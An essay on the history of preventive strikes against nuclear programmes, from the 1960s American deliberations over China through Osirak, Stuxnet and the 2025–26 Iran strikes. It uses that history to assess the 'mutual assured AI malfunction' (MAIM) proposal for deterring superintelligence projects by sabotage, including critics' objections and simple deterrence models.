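Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. The head of his arms control agency later recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple". The quotations come from *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a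 study of declassified American documents.

Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union, which had stopped helping China's nuclear programme, would join him in acting against it. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest in 1961 and rebuffed further approaches in 1963. American officials then planned their own air attacks and discussed a commando raid with Taiwan's government. Someone at a White House meeting in June 1963 raised the possibility of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese plants, according to a diary entry in the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). The planning continued after Kennedy's death. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, the military chiefs considered options in 1964 that included nuclear weapons, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote "I'm for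 this" on a memo about a possible strike.

In 1988 Bundy dismissed these discussions as talk, with no serious planning behind them. The documents that Burr and Richelson found show that there was serious planning, in which Bundy himself had taken a leading part. It is less clear whether either president was close to ordering an attack.

Several things kept the United States from attacking China's nuclear programme. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, carried out the first thorough analysis of what a Chinese bomb would mean. He concluded in late 1963 that it would not change the balance of power in East Asia, and that the United States would remain so much stronger that it did not need to change its policies (*How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China*, The Diplomat, 2017). State Department analysts also thought China wanted the bomb partly to deter an attack on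 its own territory, according to documents from the National Security Archive. Attacking without Soviet cooperation would have been very damaging politically, and by the time intelligence agencies saw that a test was near, President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning for election.

An attack might also have hit the wrong target, because American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the first bombs of the other nuclear powers had. The device that China tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium. Analysts made this mistake even though the United States had had aerial photographs of Lanzhou, the site of China's enrichment plant, since 1959. A raid planned mainly to stop plutonium production could have left the enrichment plant, the more urgent target, standing.

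### Osirak, 1981

The attack that scholars have argued about most is Israel's bombing of Osirak (or Osiraq), a 70-megawatt research reactor that France agreed to sell Iraq in 1975. Saddam Hussein publicly described the purchase as a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel first tried sabotage. Its agents blew up reactor components in France in April 1979, and may have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun operating.

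Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Reiter (2005) argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the raid caused no substantial delay. The answer depends largely on how quickly the reactor could have made plutonium, and estimates differ enormously. A bomb requires at least 5 kilograms of plutonium, even with a sophisticated design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

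| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make enough for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | about 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | about 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| An official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | not given | 4 years |
| US Central Intelligence Agency | 1 kg | 5 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | not given | 10 to 30 years |

The times for Israel, France, Iraq and the CIA are 5 kilograms divided by the yearly output. All of them are probably too short, because Iraq would also have had to deceive the IAEA's inspectors and the French technicians who worked at the site every day. Reiter reports that making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used far more fuel than normal research. France supplied the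 fuel, so it would have noticed and could have stopped supplying it.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics doubted the inspections. Iraq had kept inspectors out for several months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, and it could use wartime blackouts as an excuse to defeat the cameras. Reiter answers convincingly that some French technicians stayed on in 1980 and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Iraq could have expelled the inspectors and technicians, but it would not have made much progress without French fuel.

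More importantly, Saddam responded to the raid by committing more resources to nuclear weapons and moving the work out of sight. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) goes further than Reiter, arguing that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build a weapon to December 1979, so the two scholars disagree about whether Iraq had a real weapons programme to delay. Braut-Hegghammer considers political support for a bomb before the raid "inconsistent at best" (quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*). But she also finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years after the raid.

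Defenders of the raid reply that those ten years were crucial. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argued that the setback kept Saddam from having a bomb in time for the Gulf War of 1991, after which sanctions and inspections stopped the programme for good. This is possible, but only if Osirak would have produced a weapon during the 1980s, which the evidence about inspections and fuel makes doubtful. On balance, the raid removed a probably unpromising route to a bomb and made Saddam more determined to find another. Without the 1991 war, the raid might well have looked like a failure.

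In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar, and Syria did not rebuild it. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* describes the record of such strikes as mixed. They can halt a programme for a time, but they can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, especially when the target state already has advanced nuclear skills.

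### Stuxnet

Iran had those skills by the late 2000s. Its plant at Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, or fast-spinning cylinders. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, took control of the equipment that regulated the centrifuges' speed. It spun them too fast and then too slowly, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Press investigations attributed the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility. Brodie's assumption that the victim would always know its attacker is harder to apply to computer sabotage.

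Stuxnet did limited damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Independent analysts think Stuxnet was probably responsible, although these machines often broke down anyway. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that Obama administration officials estimated the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years. Sceptics outside the administration thought it was much shorter, because Iran's production of enriched uranium continued to rise during 2010.

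Iran replaced the broken machines, strengthened its computer security and installed thousands more centrifuges over the next few years. It accepted strict limits on enrichment only in 2015, under a negotiated agreement with extensive inspections. The United States left that agreement in 2018. The worm may have allowed more time for the negotiations, but it did not stop the programme, and its effect depended on secrecy, which ended when someone found the code.

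### The strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked the same programme with bombs and missiles. Over 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). They also hit a network of tunnels at Isfahan. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked to the press within days, estimated that the attacks had set the programme back a few months. In July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years.

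Nobody outside Iran has been able to settle the matter, because Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. The IAEA cannot account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, and Iran has not disclosed what happened to it. By June 2026 the agency said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to the Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

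Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know its exact location, its condition or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The attack destroyed large industrial plants but also ended the inspections from which other governments had learned where Iran's uranium was.

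Attackers hit Iranian nuclear facilities again in another war, which began on 28 February 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. In the quarter before the IAEA's board met that November, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station, which was undamaged. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", and said the IAEA's director general saw no technical reason to keep inspectors away.

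It is too early to tell whether Iran has given up or is trying harder. The loss of its main plants must have slowed any return to large-scale enrichment. But a state that keeps uranium close to weapons grade needs relatively little further enrichment to make a bomb, and could do it in a small, well-hidden plant. Iran may be refusing inspections to hide a weapons effort, but it may also want to hide its losses, or fear that inspectors' reports would help an enemy choose the next targets.

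### What each practice requires

Deterrence by retaliation requires an arsenal that would survive an attack, and an enemy who believes its owner would use it. The threatened damage is so great that an enemy can be quite unsure of this and still hold back. Planners also have a wide margin for error, since in the worked example the threat would still deter after the loss of more than 80% of the weapons. As long as deterrence holds, nobody has to attack, and the rivals can even sign treaties that make their threats more reliable.

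A state that relies on preventive attack has to act, and usually more than once. It must find the project and destroy something that takes a long time to replace. If the target state starts again, the attacker can keep up only if

time to find the rebuilt project + time to attack it < time to rebuild

The Osirak reactor was a good target by this measure. It stood in a known place, it was still not running six years after the contract, and France did not replace it. But Iraq's later work was secret and hard to find, so Israel lost sight of the programme it had meant to stop. Natanz was easy to find, but Iran could replace centrifuges in months. Enriched uranium is an even harder target, because a government can move it before an attack.

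Preventive attack therefore has a much narrower margin for error than retaliation. An attack that misses one plant out of four may fail, whereas a retaliatory force may still be adequate after losing three missiles out of four. Preventive attacks also get harder as they drive out inspectors and expose the attacker's methods.

The target state must also be unable to hit back too hard. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies struck. American officials kept discussing the use of force against China for some months after its 1964 nuclear test, but the most senior no longer considered an attack viable unless China first committed major aggression against a neighbour.

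## March 2025: mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the prospect of preventive attack could restrain even nuclear-armed countries. If the United States, China and Russia each expected the others to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence alone, none of them would have much reason to try.

China's progress helps explain the timing. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, the country's most advanced model yet. Later in March, Hendrycks said in the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025) that the United States could no longer assume it would stay well ahead. To him, a plan that depended on winning the race by a wide margin therefore seemed unsafe.

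Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The other two are keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and making the United States more competitive, for example by reducing its dependence on chips from Taiwan.

### Why a rival would not wait

Suppose China learns that an American company is close to building a superintelligence. China's survival is in danger whether the Americans keep or lose control of it, so its government does not have to work out which is more likely. An American president would face the same problem with a Chinese project, and Russia, which has little chance of getting there first, would face it with both the American and Chinese projects.

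Promises of peaceful use would not reassure rivals much. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, point out that Russia would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States (Hendrycks and Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025). Waiting to retaliate would not help either, because a state with a working superintelligence might be able to block the retaliation. The rival has to disable the project before it is finished. Once every government understands this, the threat of sabotage alone might be enough, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*.

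A government can accept this argument without any view on whether engineers will learn to control a superintelligence, which is useful because people disagree so much about that. But it has to believe that superintelligence is possible and fairly near, and that stopping the project is worth the risk of attacking a nuclear power. That risk depends on how violent the attack is.

### The escalation ladder

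Strategists use the term "escalation ladder" for a series of hostile acts arranged from mild to severe. The ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe has roughly five rungs:

1. Espionage, which tells a state what its rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders secretly interfere with a project so that the finished AI performs badly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet.
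3. Open cyberattacks on the power or cooling that a datacenter needs. The victim will notice these.
4. Physical attacks on datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders might consider them but that they would probably be unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

A rough calculation shows why the order matters. If a government regards a rival's superintelligence and a nuclear war as equally terrible, an attack makes sense to it only if

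chance that the project would succeed × chance that the attack stops it > chance that the attack starts a nuclear war

In an invented example, the government thinks the project has a 20% chance of success. Covert sabotage would stop it 50% of the time and has a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war. The left side is 10%, so sabotage is clearly worthwhile. A missile strike would stop the project 90% of the time but has a 30% chance of leading to war. The left side is now 18%, so the strike is not worthwhile. If new intelligence raises the project's chance of success to 60%, the left side becomes 54% and the strike looks justified.

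A threat of missile strikes becomes believable only when the rival seems close to succeeding, and by then there may be little time left to warn or negotiate. A threat of mild sabotage is believable earlier, which is a good reason to start with it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they will not need missiles.

### Why large datacenters are hard to protect

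Hendrycks and colleagues think it would take a state too long to harden its project against sabotage. No country can currently protect an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles, so the obvious alternative is to build underground. They estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, or six to ten years for a very large site that would normally take about two. It would also raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and engineers would have to work out how to cool the world's largest supercomputer inside a mountain. Rivals could see the work and attack before it was complete.

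An underground site would still need electricity, new chips and staff. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Keeping secrets from a superpower would be difficult too. In the interview, Hendrycks said more than a tenth of the top researchers at the leading American companies are Chinese nationals. Dismissing them, or requiring everyone to get a security clearance, would make the companies less competitive. He thought security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years to build.

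These arguments are mostly about time and cost. They are convincing for a state that wants to win a close race, because its rival keeps buying chips while it digs. They are weaker for a state that is willing to start early and fall behind for a while, or that finds a way to train on many small sites.

### What is already the default

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default regime, and say it needs no lengthy treaty negotiations because states only have to recognise the situation they are in. They also advise on how to maintain it. The description and the advice need different evidence, because whether states are likely to sabotage rivals' AI projects is a separate question from whether they should.

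Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM less definitely than the word "default" suggests. They write in their summary that the world is "already approaching" such a dynamic, and in their answers to common questions they refer to one that "may soon exist". Their Time article for a general audience, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility. In the interview, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet.

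Powerful states spy on each other's technology companies, can attack power systems, and would have strong reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. That makes sabotage likely if a government comes to believe a rival is about to build it. But deterrence also requires the racing state to expect sabotage and hold back because of it, and in March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues had no example of a government doing so.

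By September 2025 the claim had changed. Hendrycks and Khoja now described the default as "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack without warning or agreed limits. They described MAIM as the more stable arrangement that good policy could create from that default. This position is more plausible, and it means that the stability has to come from the measures for maintaining MAIM, since the default by itself only gives states an incentive to attack.

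Some analysts in Washington have since begun to take the possibility seriously. In a 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes discussed how a trailing state might sabotage the leader's AI, according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026).

### Measures to keep sabotage from becoming war

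Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposal to the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences to preserve mutual deterrence. They advise states to agree not to harden their largest datacenters, because even a rumour that a rival was building a hardened one could frighten others into attacking while they still could.

States should also tell each other what the rungs of the ladder are and show they are prepared to climb them. Otherwise a government whose datacenter suddenly loses power might mistake limited sabotage for the first attack in a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a mild attack can serve as a warning that worse will follow.

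Placing datacenters in remote areas would limit the harm from an attack. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance", the Cold War idea of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities. The location of the power supply matters as much as that of the building, since an attack on a power station that also serves a city would cut off electricity to homes and hospitals. Attacking a datacenter in the desert with its own power station would be much less dangerous.

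MAIM can restrain a government that has a lot to lose, but it is unlikely to restrain a terrorist group or a reckless regime with a stock of smuggled chips. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to treat AI chips somewhat like uranium, keeping detailed records of who owns them and where they go. The great powers could cooperate on this even while they compete, because none of them benefits when terrorists acquire the means to design a virus. In their strategy, chip tracking does not limit how many chips a great power can have.

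Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a datacenter that only answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding military preparations. Inspecting the inside of a datacenter could reveal many more company and military secrets than aerial photographs do, so they suggest that an AI could do the inspecting. It would examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was following the rules.

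Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives a reason to doubt that this would remove the problem. Inspections that reassure a rival also tend to expose secrets, and better AI analysis makes it easier to infer those secrets from what inspectors can see. He cites the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The number depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept, which no instrument could settle. An AI inspector that answered only yes or no would reveal less than a human team, but both governments would have to trust the software and trust that the other side had not tampered with it.

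The most cooperative measure on the list is a joint off-switch, which would let more than one state shut down a project. A government with access to the switch would not need to hack a power station or launch a missile. But the switch would also require the biggest concession from the state that owns the datacenter, since a rival could use it for selfish reasons.

### Intelligence recursion as a red line

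A threat works better when the other side knows what will trigger it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define its red line precisely. *Refining MAIM* also quotes a later post in which Hendrycks gives intelligence recursion as an example of a red line. He calls it the most credible path to superintelligence, and expects it to take months and be visible enough for rivals to disrupt.

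The definition covers only fully autonomous research, so companies that use AI to help their researchers have not crossed the line. This protects ordinary work from sabotage, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a company has crossed the line, because the company could leave a few people nominally in charge while the AIs did nearly everything.

The authors' example of 10,000 AI researchers working at 100 times human speed amounts to a huge quantity of labour:

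10,000 copies × 100 = 1,000,000 years of human research work per calendar year

Hendrycks guessed in the interview that OpenAI had about 200 researchers, so this would be 5,000 times as much labour. In the paper, he and his coauthors use a more cautious figure for how much progress would speed up, which is tenfold. One good reason not to assume a 5,000-fold speedup is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips would not grow 5,000-fold.

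Even a tenfold speedup makes delay costly:

progress made before the response = speedup × (time to detect + time to respond)

At a tenfold speedup, a rival that took one month to notice and disable a recursion would allow ten months' worth of progress at the old pace, and one that took six months would allow five years' worth. At a hundredfold speedup, one month would allow more than eight years' worth. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they think leaves plenty of time. If that time proved too short, they would have states use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier red line.

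Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to forbid recursion forever, but they write that any eventual attempt should be carefully supervised and free from the pressure of a race. Hendrycks said in the interview that other states might tolerate a project if it shared its benefits or if several countries ran it together, but only much later.

### Moratorium and monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues reject several other strategies before presenting their own. One is a voluntary moratorium, in which all the major powers stop AI development when their AIs reach some dangerous level of ability. They object that armies want the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking. Without a way to check compliance, each power would suspect the others of secret work and carry on. They call such a treaty "toothless" and argue that some states would break it without the threat of force.

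This argument resembles the one Barnard and colleagues made in 1946 against simply outlawing the bomb. It is a strong objection to a voluntary pause, but it does not apply in the same way to a treaty with inspectors and military enforcement, like the one Scher and colleagues published later in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja say that wary rivals would accept a halt only if they could detect violations and stop them, and that treaty is meant to let them do both.

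The other strategy Hendrycks and colleagues reject is a monopoly, in which a single project builds the most advanced AI. The main example is a proposal from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They reply that satellites would spot the site and that China would respond before the project either succeeded or got out of control.

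Hendrycks and colleagues put an international consortium in the same category as a Manhattan Project. They mention it only briefly, as a variant that has attracted less interest from policymakers. It would resemble the Baruch Plan, which a chart in their paper lists as a "high control" approach. The classification makes sense in one way, since the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have had a monopoly on dangerous work. But China has an obvious motive to sabotage an American superintelligence and much less of one to sabotage a project in which it is a partner. The threat of sabotage therefore doesn't rule out a consortium as it does a Manhattan Project, though rivals would still have to agree on who runs the consortium and how they share the results. The supervised recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues would eventually allow might look similar to such a consortium.

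### The ancestry of MAIM

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes MAIM as an adaptation of it. MAIM's proponents initially used the language of both pre-emption and retaliation. Their article for Time refers to "preemptive sabotage" and, a paragraph later, to provoking retaliation, and their paper ends by warning of a "retaliatory response". Hendrycks said in the interview that he had used the acronym largely to allude to MAD and that there were many differences. In September 2025, three months after the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, he and Khoja distinguished the two much more clearly, writing that MAD depends on retaliation while MAIM is pre-emption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

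The later account is right on the central point. Under MAD a government retaliates after it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it attacks because of what a rival is building, before the rival has used or even finished it. Strictly, this is preventive rather than pre-emptive attack. MAIM's methods and its heavy reliance on intelligence also come from the history of preventive attack, with Stuxnet as a model for the lower rungs of escalation and the air raids on reactors for the higher ones. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the victim does not need to know who sabotaged its project, because the expected loss deters it anyway. Brodie's retaliation could deter an attacker only if the attacker expected its victim to know whom to hit.

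A simple model shows why retaliation would be a poor basis for MAIM. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works out how valuable the prize of a successful nuclear first strike would have to be before a state preferred striking to waiting:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here V is the value of the prize, I the loss from acting itself, D the damage from nuclear retaliation, and π the chance that the first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, in arbitrary units, a strike with a 90% chance of working makes sense only if the prize is worth more than about 122. With a 10% chance, the threshold rises to 9,100. Weapons that survive an attack therefore make striking first unattractive, and a state that waits can expect to survive.

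The same paper argues that the state that comes second in a race for advanced AI has no such protection. If the leader succeeds, it dominates everyone else, and if it loses control of its AI, the other state is ruined too. A state that has fallen behind therefore cannot count on punishing the winner afterwards. This assumes that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence, which is uncertain. But MAIM depends on states fearing that it would, so MAIM's supporters can hardly rely on retaliation after a superintelligence exists.

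*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that, unlike MAIM, is truly retaliatory. States would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. The threat of force would protect datacenters, whereas under MAIM it endangers them.

Most of the maintenance measures come from the tradition of retaliation and the arms control that grew up around it. These include keeping a clear escalation ladder, placing targets away from cities and agreeing to remain vulnerable. The requirement that the players be rational comes from the same tradition, as does the top rung of the ladder, which threatens punishment.

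The comparison with the ABM Treaty is only partly convincing. That treaty left cities exposed so that retaliation would remain possible, but it let both superpowers protect their missiles in silos and submarines, which made a first strike less tempting. A ban on hardening datacenters would keep a first strike on them easy. Datacenters would be exposed as cities were, but the authors hope that an attacker could destroy one without setting off a nuclear war. Daley also notes that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting parity, and that a race which might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no similar basis for restraint. The leader in AI would be giving up protection that it needs more than its rival does.

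Other features of MAIM have no close precedent in either tradition. Past preventive attacks were one-sided. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, but neither country imagined a deal in which both would keep their reactors within easy reach of the other's bombers. Under MAIM, rivals with similar projects would all accept that kind of exposure. The danger of losing control is also new, because a half-built atomic bomb didn't threaten the country building it, whereas a recursion could harm its owner first. That gives even the leading state a possible reason to welcome restraint. Chip tracking descends from the control of uranium, which began with the 1946 plan and continued in the IAEA's safeguards, but AI inspectors and joint off-switches have no real nuclear precedent.

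MAIM is therefore mainly a policy of preventive attack, with rules borrowed from arms control. It leaves as little room for error as past preventive attacks did, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that it can hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

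## April 2025 to 2026: would the threat of sabotage deter?

By mid-April 2025 several analysts had published detailed criticisms of MAIM. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in a commentary that the threat was hard to believe and would make war more likely. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compared MAIM unfavourably with MAD. David Abecassis of MIRI tested it against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

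1. A state cannot take the unwanted step without crossing the red line.
2. Other states can monitor the line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. Their ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Their willingness to carry it out is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the racing state could gain.
7. The racing state's government responds to costs and benefits.

Wildeford and Delaney argued that MAIM lacks most of the features that make MAD work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible on its way and easy to trace. The victim's own weapons survive it and will very probably reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand the whole situation. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM does not rely on retaliation and should not be judged by its standards. They are right that MAIM does not depend on tracing an attack or surviving one, since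 the saboteur moves first. But most of the comparison still stands, because a state that wants to stop a project has to recognise it, reach it and disable it, and its rival has to expect all this in advance.

### Can a state define the red line and see when a rival crosses it?

Abecassis objects that a state that waits for an intelligence recursion, Hendrycks's example of a red line, would be reacting about as late as possible. A company can legally let AIs write software on their own, and the step from there to a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal could be very short.

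A company could also approach the line gradually, so that no single model would look like a good reason to attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. If each new model made AI research a quarter faster than the last, ten models would make it more than nine times as fast, close to the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and his coauthors expect from a recursion.

One remedy is to draw the line earlier, for instance at models that can carry out very sophisticated cyberattacks, but Abecassis sees three difficulties. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that only wants a model to be better at programming will also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. And they can raise a model's abilities considerably after testing it, through further training or by connecting it to other software. A foreign intelligence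 service has less access to the models than their developers do, so it would find these abilities even harder to judge.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require "reasonable" behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks), are too vague to be useful. They want governments to keep telling each other how they would respond to specific developments.

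A vague threat may deter attacks on a power grid. But a government knows at once when its grid goes down, whereas a company can automate its research without anyone outside noticing. Regular talks would help with communicating the line, Abecassis's third condition, but much less with monitoring it, the second.

Jason Ross Arnold, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, emphasised this problem. If states can see little of each other's AI work, a sudden jump in ability may surprise them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain that the amount of warning depends on how companies make progress. A large pre-training run uses many thousands of chips, so a rival can fairly easily find and disrupt it. A small amount of further training of an existing model might give no warning. Since recent gains have come increasingly from further training, this trend works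 against MAIM.

MAIM would also require AI projects to be secure enough to keep out non-state thieves, such as terrorists, but insecure enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage, as Barnett and Scher point out. This level of security is possible because the best intelligence agencies have far more money, staff and patience than criminals do. But no company knows exactly how skilled either kind of intruder is, so a company aiming for this level could easily make its security too weak or too strong.

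In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might not want American companies to adopt the strongest cybersecurity, since a rival that can hack a datacenter has less need to bomb it. A reader defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article went further and counted stealing a model as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Being able to steal a model might reassure a government that fears domination, but not one that fears an accident.

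With inspections, a company could lock out thieves and still admit a rival's inspectors. But Abecassis notes that under MAIM, states are supposed to win inspections by making threats, and they may first need inspections to know when to carry out those threats.

### Can sabotage stop a project, or only delay it?

Developers watch training runs closely and regularly save copies of the model. If hackers spoil a run, Abecassis argues, the developers will probably notice and can go back to a copy from before the damage. Malicious code that destroys chips could do more lasting harm, but Stuxnet, the best-known precedent, had only a limited effect. AI chips also vary in design and belong to many operators, some of whom would have time to switch off the power once an attack began elsewhere.

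Missile strikes would also struggle to cover enough targets. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), repeats the RAND commentary's claim that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a government can rebuild a datacenter or move training elsewhere. Abecassis has seen players in crisis exercises repeatedly sabotage each other's projects without halting AI development, though he calls this a limited sample.

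Barnett and Scher ask whether a state could keep sabotaging a project for years. Defenders repair the weaknesses that each attack exposes, so the attacker may eventually run out of methods. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first attack costs a project six months and each later one costs half as much as the one before:

total delay = 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

The delay never exceeds a year, however many times the attacker tries. A better-supplied attacker would cause a longer delay, especially if it could block deliveries of new chips. This would still only be a delay, but a long one might be enough if governments used the time to reach an agreement.

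A delay is also a weak threat. Rehman and his colleagues argued that a state that stops its AI project to avoid sabotage loses the project, and so does a state that ignores the threat and is sabotaged. If the losses are essentially the same, the state might as well go ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government that races despite the threat. If its rivals say they are especially likely to sabotage recursion, that government has a reason to choose slower and safer methods. It also has to spend money and effort on protecting its datacenters, which leaves less for research. If it refuses inspections and carries on after several mild attacks, other states will have good evidence of what it intends.

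These benefits are real but fall short of the deterrence that *Superintelligence Strategy* had proposed. Hendrycks and Khoja still expect the full response to deter in practice, but that depends on making the racing state fear something worse than a delay.

### A worked model: from denial to punishment

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much worse it would have to be. A government is deciding whether to race for superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a chance q that a rival wins anyway, which would cost it R. If it races, it pays a cost c. Sabotage stops its project with probability s, in which case it suffers additional harm D from the attack and a rival may still win. If sabotage fails, it gains V and no longer has to fear the rival. So

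value of racing = (1 − s) × V − s × (D + qR) − c

value of holding back = −qR

The government holds back if racing is worth less, which simplifies to

(1 − s)(V + qR) < sD + c

The left side is what the government can expect to gain by getting past the saboteurs, and the right side is what it can expect to pay. Let V = 100, q = 0.2, R = 100 and c = 5. The chance of stopping the project then has to exceed these values:

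| Harm from being attacked (D) | Chance that sabotage stops the project (s) must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.36 |

The top row corresponds to the objection by Rehman and his colleagues, in which the attacked state loses only its project. A D of 10 might represent some ruined chips and a damaged power station. With a threat this limited, deterrence by denial works only if sabotage succeeds almost nine times out of ten.

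That is hard to achieve, because s is the chance that the rival detects the project, decides to attack, and succeeds. For s to reach 0.88, each of these steps would need a probability of about 0.96. If each were 0.8, s would be only 0.51, and D would have to exceed about 105, which is more than the whole prize.

A state that cannot be confident of stopping the project therefore has to threaten much more harm, which means relying on punishment. Abecassis reached the same conclusion without a formal model, and warned that punishment carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would also be dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, because it would then depend on threatening missile strikes alone.

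The result also depends on how much the government wants to win. If it thinks it might well lose control of its own superintelligence, V could fall from 100 to, say, 20. With D at 10, s would then have to exceed only 0.70. Persuading leaders that the technology is dangerous to its owners could help deterrence as much as a fivefold increase in the threatened harm.

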